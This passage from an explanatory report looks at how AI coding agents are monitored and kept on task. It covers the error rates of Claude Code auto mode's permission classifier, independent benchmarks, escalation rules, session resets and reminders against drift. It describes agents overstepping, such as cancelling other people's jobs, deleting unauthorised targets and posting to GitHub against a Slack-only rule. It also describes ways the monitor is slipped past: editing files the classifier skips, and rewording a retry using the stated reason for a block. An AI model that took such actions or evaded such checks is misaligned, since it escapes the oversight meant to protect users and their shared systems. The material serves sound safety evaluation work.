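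False alarms also accumulate within a session. If an agent takes 200 good actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a mistaken block, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 0.55$$

More than half of such sessions would therefore meet at least one false block.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The 83% and 0.4% come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so the error rates matter to many people.

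An action goes through up to three steps:

1. Reading and searching need no check, and neither do edits to files inside the project folder. The argument for exempting edits is that users can review them through version control, which keeps a record of every change.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
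3. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same input again with written reasoning and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

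| | Good actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, 52 real cases | Data theft missed, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions the filter catches. If 1 action in 1,000 were bad, about 1% of the filter's alarms would be real, compared with 17% of the full system's. The filter alone would block about 17 of every 200 good actions, which would make it close to unusable.

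The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. The 10,000 ordinary calls also came from Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic does not say whether they included reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they did, the false-alarm rate for the actions that the classifier examines would be higher than 0.4%.

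A stricter threshold might not fix most of the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites shared history, but treated a vague request, like "clean up the PR", as consent to that command. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

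Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test with the UK AI safety company Apollo Research. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its environment, including whether a repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

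This is decent evidence of improvement, but the 7% miss rate does not replace the earlier 17%, because the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than ordinary overreach. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. It did not publish the false-alarm rate before and after the change, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of all kinds, including harmless ones.

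The one piece of field data on how often blocks occur comes from Anthropic, which says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block. At 0.4% per action, that would match sessions with about 26 good actions each, far fewer than the 200 in the example. It could also mean that blocks cluster in a few sessions. The figure includes correct blocks and comes from a promotional post, so it is weak evidence of how much sound work the classifier stopped.

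### Why an independent test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that are deliberately vague about what the agent may touch. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment where other people's jobs had similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. Another Claude model compared each action with those rules, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

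| Actions that changed something | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The exemption for project edits explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. The simulated environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and the classifier never examined the edit. In most software projects an edit to a source file is easier to review and reverse, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the problem of misses from such edits. Excluding the edits still leaves a miss rate of 70%.

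Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. The classifier also lacks the tool results that would show who owns a job, and Anthropic acknowledges that it therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

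The result is still relevant to ordinary use. Anthropic's post lists two examples of behaviour that auto mode is designed to block. In one, an agent is told "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name. In the other, it is told "clean up old branches". Auto mode allowed 17 of 32 unsafe actions in the job-cancellation tasks and 17 of 22 in the branch-cleanup tasks. A user who gives vague instructions around shared resources should expect a miss rate well above 17%, though perhaps not as high as 81%.

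Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The gain came from service restarts. Auto mode made no difference on tasks involving branches or jobs, and slightly reduced success on those involving stored files.

The results also show the threshold trade-off in practice. The classifier behaved much as if its threshold were lower when a request concerned production systems instead of low-impact ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its rate of mistaken blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

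Despite the high error rates, 27 of the 49 alarms in this test (55%) were real. That is three times the share in the base-rate example, even though this monitor was worse in both respects. The share was higher because more than half of the actions in the benchmark were unsafe. An operator who judges monitors only by the share of their alarms that are real could easily prefer the worse one.

### Better evidence can reduce both errors

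Moving a threshold trades false alarms for missed problems, or the reverse, but giving the monitor better evidence can reduce both. The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project has stored under the name `clean`, which may remove temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system built to address this problem. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there, and gives a language model a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the network connections attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

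The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly damaged a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approving model, with the command text only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
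| The same model, with the full dialogue as well | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with the dialogue and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the dialogue made the approving model stricter, which reduced harm but blocked more safe work. Adding the observed effects reduced harm further and almost eliminated the mistaken blocks. Asking the same model to predict the effects from the command and the files it used also reduced harm, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

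These tasks came from the developers of the competing system and hid the harm where a text-based check cannot find it. The researchers also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 62.7% does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. On 682 more varied tasks the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8% of runs under auto mode, 6.7% under Caper and 19.7% with no approval. A weaker approving model allowed more harm when it had the effects report (33.3%, up from 25.5%), although its mistaken blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%. The method can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as a message or an upload, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run.

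Operators can give auto mode some of the missing information themselves. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier initially treats only the working folder and the current project's repositories as trusted, so it may block routine uploads to a company's other systems. Naming the company's code-hosting account and main internal services removes the most common false alarms. Operators write these entries as ordinary sentences, so they adjust the threshold with descriptions rather than a number. An overly generous description could let bad actions through.

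For a few known dangers, a fixed rule is better than any threshold. For example, an operator can require a person's approval for every pull request, and the classifier cannot override this. A rule that the user states only in conversation is less durable. Anthropic warns that the classifier may stop enforcing it if Claude Code shortens a long context and removes the message that contained it, which is a form of drift in the monitor.

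### Counting alarms before escalating

When an alarm blocks an action, auto mode lets the session continue. It tells the agent why the action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 across the session, it stops the agent and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, nobody can give that approval, so Claude Code ends the process.

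Under a rule that acts only after three blocks in a row, most false alarms do little harm, because a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. If mistaken blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row somewhere in 200 good actions would be about 1 in 80,000. But agents often respond to a block by trying something similar, which the classifier may block for the same mistaken reason. If each mistaken block made another one 50% likely on the next attempt, about 18% of those 200-action sessions would reach three in a row. Nobody has published the real probability that one mistaken block follows another, and it affects how often this rule is triggered by mistake far more than the 0.4% rate does.

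The limit of 20 total blocks is meant to catch an agent that mixes blocked attempts with permitted ones and so never reaches three blocks in a row. Unlike CUSUM, this count does not subtract an allowance for false alarms from normal work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 good actions on average, so a long enough session will probably stop even if nothing is wrong. A limit that grew with the number of actions would avoid this.

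Allowing retries also gives a persistent agent more chances. If it tries three versions of a forbidden action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. This figure is probably too high for an agent that follows the instruction to look for a safer route, but it may be too low for one that uses the stated reason for each block to disguise its next attempt. Escalating after two blocks would lower the figure to 31%, but two mistaken blocks in a row would then end an unattended job.

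## Does resetting the session restore normal behaviour?

In tests with chat models, resetting the session usually recovers much of the lost accuracy if the software removes the history and keeps what the user asked for. Telling the model to ignore the history often fails. The evidence for agents that use tools is less encouraging, and in one customer-service test no form of reset did better than leaving the session alone.

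Nearly all of this research measures wrong answers rather than broken rules, so it is only indirect evidence about an agent that posts to GitHub against its instructions.

### The decline that a reset is meant to cure

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that reveal one detail at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and may mention the melting only in the last message. A model that has already answered "three hours" must then correct its answer to five.

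The researchers gave the instructions to 15 models in three ways: the original text in one message, all the shards as a list in one message, and one shard per turn from a simulated user. They ran each combination ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations across six tasks, including writing code and summarising documents.

Scores averaged 39% lower when the details arrived over several turns. When the same details were given all at once as a list, scores were 95.1% of those for the original text, so splitting the text lost little information. The scoring also favoured the gradual version, because on most tasks a correct answer at any point in the conversation counted as a success.

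Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on those answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined even when the instruction was split into only two parts, so a cap on the number of turns would not prevent the problem. Models did not decline on a translation task, where they could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

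The problem persists in at least one newer model. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, tested GPT-5.4-mini on 107 database questions. The model answered 94.4% correctly when it received each question in a single message and 56.1% when the details arrived gradually. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 40.2% on the same kind of task. The two studies used somewhat different prompts, but the decline seems to have shrunk. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and the largest current systems may do better.

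(This decline is not quite behavioural drift as defined earlier, because the baseline is the same model given the whole task at once rather than a record of its earlier behaviour.)

### ERGO: resetting when uncertainty jumps

*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) proposed an automatic reset for these conversations. It uses entropy, which is near zero when one candidate for the next token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, a 90–10 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has an entropy of 0.69.

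1. As the model writes a reply, the software computes the entropy at each token and averages it over the reply.
2. It subtracts the average for the previous reply. If the rise exceeds a threshold, it starts a reset.
3. The model receives the user's messages so far, without its own replies, and rewrites them as a single prompt.
4. A fresh copy of the model, with no history, answers that prompt.
5. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer, and the software drops everything before them.

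If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, then

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v), \qquad \bar{H}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

and a reset occurs after turn $t$ when $\bar{H}^{(t)} - \bar{H}^{(t-1)} > \tau$.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the threshold $\tau$ was 0.03. Suppose a user asks Llama for a database query that lists a shop's customers, then limits it to people who ordered last year, then adds that cancelled orders don't count. The average entropies of the three replies are 0.21, 0.22 and 0.27. The last rise is 0.05, which is above the threshold, so Llama condenses the three messages into one request for customers with at least one uncancelled order last year. A fresh copy of Llama then writes the query without seeing the earlier attempts.

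On real benchmark questions of this type, Llama got 25.9% right without resets and 64.3% with them. Laban and Hayashi measured 64.1% when Llama received the original question in a single message, so the resets seem to have recovered the whole loss. The scoring may have favoured ERGO somewhat, because Llama had several chances to answer correctly with ERGO but only one with a single message.

Across five models and five tasks, 24 of 25 scores were higher with ERGO. The exception was Llama's score for captioning data tables, which fell from 13.3 to 12.3 on a 100-point scale. Khalid and colleagues say that Llama struggled to rewrite a prompt containing a full table. A reset that depends on rewriting can therefore lose details even when the user's messages contain everything the model needs.

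Khalid and colleagues took the scores for conversations without resets from the earlier study instead of rerunning them, so the measured benefit of ERGO includes the effect of any other difference between the two set-ups. This is a serious problem for the larger models. GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, but ERGO reset it only once per 51 shards, or about once every eight or nine questions. Even if every reset had turned a certain failure into a success, the gain could not have exceeded 12 points. If the reported reset rate is right, at least half of GPT-4o's improvement must have had another cause. The objection does not apply to Llama, which was reset about once every five shards, or roughly once per question.

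ERGO's trigger compares each reply only with the one before, so, like a short rolling baseline, it can miss gradual drift. If Llama's entropy rose by 0.02 per turn for twenty turns, ERGO would never reset it. The trigger would also miss a model that gives wrong answers or breaks rules with high confidence. OpenAI's interface supplied probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which made the entropy estimates less reliable for short replies.

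### Does the timing of a reset matter?

Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random moments and resets after every five shards. The comparison used only Llama, with 50 questions for each of three tasks.

On database questions, ERGO gained 40.0 percentage points with 96 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 26.1 points with 44. ERGO may have gained more only because it reset the model more than twice as often. The fixed schedule gained more per reset (0.59 points, against 0.42 for ERGO).

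The task of writing commands for other software is a better test, because ERGO used fewer resets there (41) than either alternative. ERGO gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. But its four-point lead over the fixed schedule amounts to two questions in 50, which could easily be luck. Reminders can also follow either a schedule or a trigger, so a similar question arises there.

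There is some evidence that resetting too often doesn't help. When Khalid and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy caused a reset, Llama did no better than at 0.03 and sometimes did worse. At 0.08, the highest threshold they tried, it had the fewest resets and the smallest gains.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, which proposes a competing method, also casts doubt on the value of waiting for a jump in entropy. It tested several methods on conversations that GPT-5-mini had often got wrong, with about 20 to 25 conversations per task. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

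| | Maths | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0% | 15.8% | 4.0% |
| ERGO | 80.0% | 43.9% | 12.0% |
| All the model's replies removed | 85.0% | 73.7% | 32.0% |

ERGO helped on all three tasks, but removing the model's replies from the context helped more. Removal suits these tasks because the user's messages together contain the whole question. An operator with similar tasks may not need a sophisticated trigger for resets.

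### Why asking a model to ignore its history is different

Laban and Hayashi also tried restating all the user's details at the end of a conversation that had introduced them gradually, without deleting anything. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the restatement and 59.1 without it. It scored 90.9 when the same details arrived in a single message with no earlier conversation. The model had all the details in both the restated and single-message versions, so the 14-point difference between them shows roughly how much the earlier conversation lowered the score.

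Shnaidman (2026) tested this more directly in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. Seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights each, answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic subjects. This gives 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

In each conversation, the user recommended the same wrong answer three times, first saying that it "might be" right, then that they were "pretty sure", then that it was "definitely" correct. Shnaidman then applied one of several resets and asked the question again. One question was who objectively makes the best burgers. In a fresh session, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered that people disagree. After the user pressed for McDonald's and then asked the model to reset, it still chose McDonald's.

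The main measure is the extra probability that remains on the wrong answer $w$:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after reset}}(w) - p_{\text{fresh}}(w)$$

On average, the models assigned the wrong answer a probability of 0.101 in a fresh session and 0.404 after a verbal reset, a difference ($\Delta$) of 0.303. The wrong answer ranked first in 41.2% of cases.

Shnaidman also set a strict test of recovery for each of the 14 pairs. $\Delta$ had to be within 0.025 of zero. Compared with the fresh session, accuracy could be at most one percentage point lower, and the probability of the correct answer at most 0.025 lower. Two measures of the model's confidence, its entropy and the probability of its top answer, also had to stay close to their fresh-session values.

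| Response | Earlier conversation still in the context | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to reset and ignore the user's preference | All | 2 |
| Have the user retract the claim | All | 2 |
| Add a system instruction to ignore unsupported claims | All | 2 |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | All | 3 |
| Replace the history with a neutral summary | A brief note that someone discussed the options | 11 |
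| Rebuild the factual state | The question, the options and a note excluding user claims | 12 |
| Delete the history but keep the reset request | None | 14 |
| Delete the history entirely | None | 14 |

Complete deletion was guaranteed a perfect score because it left a prompt identical to the one in the fresh session. The "summary" used in one of the two partial methods was a fixed sentence that Shnaidman wrote in advance and that did not mention the false claim. A model that summarises a real conversation may well keep the claim.

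A model can also fail the strict test by overcorrecting. After a verbal reset, Llama 3.1 8B assigned the wrong answers on TruthfulQA a probability 0.058 lower than in a fresh session, which is outside the tolerance. But most of the failures were in the harmful direction, and some were very large, such as the $\Delta$ of 0.734 for Gemma 2 2B on MMLU-Pro.

The two kinds of reset differ because they leave the model with different contexts. Let $h$ be the history, $r$ the request to ignore it and $q$ the question. After a verbal reset, the model draws its answer from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid h, r, q)$. After a deletion, it draws from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$, as in a fresh session. The two distributions match only if $r$ cancels every effect of $h$. Training may make a model better at ignoring $h$ when asked, but nothing guarantees that the distributions will match.

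Shnaidman found that the bias disappeared only when all of the user's false claims were deleted from the conversation. In the five pairs chosen for this test, which all had a large bias after a verbal reset, $\Delta$ averaged 0.462 with the full history. Removing the most forceful claim lowered it to 0.408, removing the two most forceful lowered it to 0.278, and removing the tentative first suggestion as well lowered it to 0.001. Neutral conversations with the same number of turns left no bias, so length was not the cause. The deleted turns also contained the model's replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's tendency to stick to its earlier answers.

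Verbal resets might work better in more capable models. After a verbal reset, Qwen2.5-14B chose the recommended wrong answer on only 11.7% of TruthfulQA questions, but it still did so on 37.2% of MMLU-Pro questions. All seven models tested are small by current standards.

GPT-5-mini, which is newer, had a related problem in tests of AC3, the method that *Agentic Context Management* introduces. AC3 resets a conversation as follows:

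1. One call to a model reads only the user's messages and writes a full description of the task.
2. Another call compares the assistant's work so far with that description and lists what is right and wrong.
3. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the task description, the work it judged correct and the user's latest message.

In another version of AC3, the first call could see the assistant's replies, and its analysis was added to the conversation instead of replacing it. Accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database questions. Instructing the model to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap. These were single runs on about 20 conversations each, but the differences are large. A model that prepares the new context for a reset should probably not see the material the reset is meant to remove.

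Verbal resets can work if they come with strong enough evidence. When Shnaidman kept the full history but added "trusted evidence", accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. However, the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and an operator who already had the right answer would seldom need to ask the model.

### When the history contains something the model needs

Deleting the entire history of a real conversation makes a model's later responses worse. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took conversations from two public collections and had four models answer the users' later messages with different amounts of the history. Response quality, as judged by GPT-5, fell substantially when the models saw only the latest message. A classifier found that only 36.4% of the later messages were understandable without any history.

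Removing only part of the history worked much better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the most recent exchange, often matched or beat keeping the full history, with about an eighth as much text. In one case, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

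Summaries are less useful when the history contains an unnoticed mistake, because a faithful summary preserves it. In the 107 database conversations with GPT-5.4-mini, AC3's developers had a model condense the history faithfully at each turn. Accuracy was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in a repeat, compared with 56.1% for the full history and 75.7% for AC3's reset. None of the 340 summaries they checked flagged an error by the assistant. The result probably differs from Huang and colleagues' because many ordinary chats contain no serious early error, while a question that arrives piece by piece makes one likely.

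When its developers tested AC3's reset on difficult conversations with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, it corrected 350 of the 1,668 final answers but turned 93 right answers wrong. About 57% of the answers were right without the reset, so it corrected roughly 50% of the wrong answers and spoiled roughly 10% of the right ones. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since the models can give different answers to the same history. Taken at face value, the rates mean that resetting every session would do more harm than good if fewer than about one in six would otherwise fail.

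On these benchmark conversations, AC3 was almost an unconditional reset. It flagged a problem in 94 to 99% of the turns it examined, rather than picking out only the bad parts. The developers planted one false and one true statement in each of 126 conversations. The reset removed the false statement in 123 of them, but it usually removed the true one as well. AC3 works on these tasks because the user's messages are enough to rebuild the request. It is much less useful when important facts appear only in the assistant's turns.

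Tool use is the clearest example. In tau2-bench, an agent helps a customer with a phone problem by running diagnostic checks, and the results appear only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Each percentage below is the average of three runs on 19 tasks.

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Assistant's turns removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
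| AC3, with at most three resets | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |

Without the assistant's turns, the agent had no record of its checks and repeated them until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this by writing the known state of the phone into the new context. It still scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full history, although differences of that size could be due to chance in such a small test.

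There may also have been little for a reset to fix. One of the developers read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini with the full history and thought that bad context had caused only one. In the others, the agent had usually run out of steps or never tried the right remedy. This is one person's informal judgement, but it fits the results. A failed run is weak evidence of bad context, so an operator should have some other reason to suspect that the history caused the failure before resetting an agent.

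For the coding agent with the Slack-only rule, these results suggest a selective reset. The new context would contain the operator's instructions word for word, the results of completed experiments and a list of actions already taken. It would leave out the agent's explanations and abandoned plans. None of these studies tested this exact combination on an agent that had started to break rules, so it is only a reasonable guess.

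### What a reset cannot undo

A reset changes what the model reads next, but it does not reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as editing files or sending messages. Reversing those actions is a separate operation, called a step rollback.

An agent that loses the record of an action may also repeat it. Repeating a diagnostic check wastes a little time, but paying a supplier or emailing a customer twice is a new error caused by the reset. Any list of completed actions given to the agent after the reset should come from the tool logs rather than the agent's own account, which may be wrong.

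Resetting the session may not be enough if the agent has persistent memory. Some coding agents store bug fixes and general rules in files, then read them in later sessions. If the agent has written "submit results on GitHub" in such a file, a fresh session can begin with the same mistake already in its context. Shnaidman did not test assistants with persistent memory, so the finding of perfect recovery after deletion does not cover them. An operator would also have to inspect the notes and remove or correct anything written after the problem began.

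The original cause may also still be in the workspace. A reset does not remove the coding agent's file of contest rules, so the agent may well open it again and reach the same conclusion. In that case the operator needs to remove the file, state in the new instructions that the file's submission rules do not apply, or block access to GitHub.

Operators should also save a copy of the history before deleting it from the context. It may be the only record of what led the agent to act as it did, and without it a reviewer would struggle to tell whether the alarm was false.

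## Can reminders correct drift while the session continues?

Reminders usually slow drift but do not stop it. A reminder repeats the instructions or adds a correction without deleting anything from the context, so the agent keeps its useful findings but also whatever caused the drift. The most effective reminders in tests so far name the behaviour that has changed, although the main evidence for this comes from simulated students rather than working agents.

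A reminder repeats an instruction at the end of a long history, where it may influence the next output more than it did at the start. Reminders should help less if the model can restate the rule but breaks it anyway, as in most of the failures that Zhu and Yuan counted.

In Laban and Hayashi's tests, restating the user's details at the end of a conversation recovered only part of the accuracy that GPT-4o had lost. Repeating them more often may not help. Khalid and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored an average of 44.3 with no restatement, 57.7 with one at the end and 54.0 with repetition at every turn.

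### Reminding simulated students of their persona

The largest controlled comparison of reminders comes from Leins and colleagues. They had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. They tested six conditions and ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, symptom level and condition, or 1,200 in total. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student.

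After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated the latest four messages for 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The student's score is the average of the judges' totals, out of 54. The score at the first of the seven checkpoints is the baseline. Without reminders, the students gradually stopped showing symptoms, and their average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

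The researchers tried three kinds of message:

- A short reminder told the model, in two fixed sentences, to remember the persona in its system prompt and reflect it naturally.
- A full reminder repeated the entire persona.
- A specific instruction named the behaviour to correct. A monitor model received the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences of guidance. If a student no longer seemed restless, for example, the monitor might suggest mentioning how hard it was to sit through a lecture.

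On the fixed schedule, the message came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. In the triggered conditions, it came after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 where the score was at least about 4.3 points away from the baseline. The specific instruction had only a triggered version.

| Message | Timing | Median number sent | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
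| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages come from a statistical model and cover only the period after the second checkpoint, because no message could have had an effect before then. Over the whole conversation, students without reminders lost 19.9 points and those with specific instructions lost 7.7, which is 61% less. A large part of the drift happened in the first eight turns, so an operator who waits that long to intervene is too late to prevent much of it.

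Repeating the full persona did better than the short reminder overall (p = 0.008), but the difference was not significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately. The short reminder also had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms.

The effects wore off quickly. In the fixed-schedule conversations, scores fell by about 5 points between checkpoints when there was no message in between. They fell by 0.6 points when there was a short reminder and rose by 0.8 when there was a full persona message. The 5-point figure includes the steep early decline, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The software showed each message to the model for only one reply and then removed it. The judges rated two student replies at a time, so at most one of the two had the message in its context.

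The 87% result needs more caution than the others. Leins and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. Unlike the other messages, the specific instruction drew on an extra model, the recent conversation and the symptom ratings. The judges then scored the students on the same 18 symptoms that the monitor had been told to correct, so the instruction may have led the model to match the questionnaire rather than play the student better.

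Another weakness is that the same four models served as both students and judges. The judges agreed closely with one another (the reliability of their average was 0.97), but no human ratings show that they were right. DeepSeek also played the friend and wrote the specific instructions. Because the baseline came from the student's own first replies, a message could restore a poor portrayal as easily as a good one.

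A persona fading is also very different from a coding agent breaking a rule. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent to the specific instruction would be a message such as "Your last report went to GitHub. Post results only to Slack." This seems likely to work better than repeating the whole system prompt, but Leins and colleagues did not test a message like this.

### Does a trigger work better than a fixed schedule?

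Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage for triggered reminders over reminders on a fixed schedule. Scores fell 0.11 points per checkpoint faster with the fixed schedule, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.77). Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.29 points per checkpoint, is about an eighth of the rate at which scores fell without reminders.

They conclude that monitoring is more useful for choosing what to correct than when. This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence about timing comes from a trigger that went off almost constantly. Without reminders, scores fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints, nearly twice the drop needed to set off the trigger. In the median conversation with triggered short reminders, the software sent one at all five opportunities. The experiment therefore mostly compared three messages with four or five, and the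 extra ones achieved little.

Triggered messages did better at checkpoints 4 and 6, when students on the fixed schedule had gone longest without a message. The advantage therefore probably reflects how often the messages came rather than good timing. In separate runs where the fixed schedule sent a message after every checkpoint from 2 to 6, the short reminder raised scores at checkpoint 6 by 3.4 points and the full persona raised them by 4.6.

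This seems to conflict with ERGO, whose resets worked better when a jump in the model's uncertainty triggered them than when they followed a schedule. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence that triggered resets worked better is thin. Several differences in design could also explain the conflict.

The harm from acting at the wrong time probably matters most. A needless reminder adds a little text, while a needless reset can lose details of the task, as Khalid and colleagues warn. A trigger that prevents needless resets is therefore more useful than one that prevents needless reminders.

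The failures also differed. ERGO's test conversations gave the model a problem piece by piece, and it could go wrong when one particular detail arrived. The simulated students drifted more or less steadily. Steady drift has no single moment to detect, so a schedule can deal with it as well as a trigger can.

ERGO also reacts faster. It measures uncertainty in every reply and can reset immediately. The student experiment waited for four turns of ratings and a large enough gap from the baseline, so the drift had already happened before it could respond.

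Neither study gave the triggered and fixed conditions the same number of interventions, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. Until a study does, a fixed schedule is a sensible default for reminders because it needs no monitor. A trigger is more likely to be worthwhile when the intervention is disruptive or failures are sudden.

Developers can also tie a reminder to an action instead of a sign of drift. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that receives short, single-purpose reminders just before decisions it might otherwise get wrong. The agent with the Slack-only rule would get a reminder before any upload. OpenDev presents its reminders as user messages because, in early experiments, the model followed user messages noticeably more often than system messages. It also limits how often some reminders repeat, so that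 it doesn't get stuck in a loop if it ignores one. Tying reminders to actions avoids waiting for drift to show, but neither of the timing experiments tested it.

### Goal reminders and the claim that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower this level. They had three open-weight models play customers in tau-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. Each customer had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In one of the two conditions they compared, the software restated this goal at turns 4 and 7.

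The researchers measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation history:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

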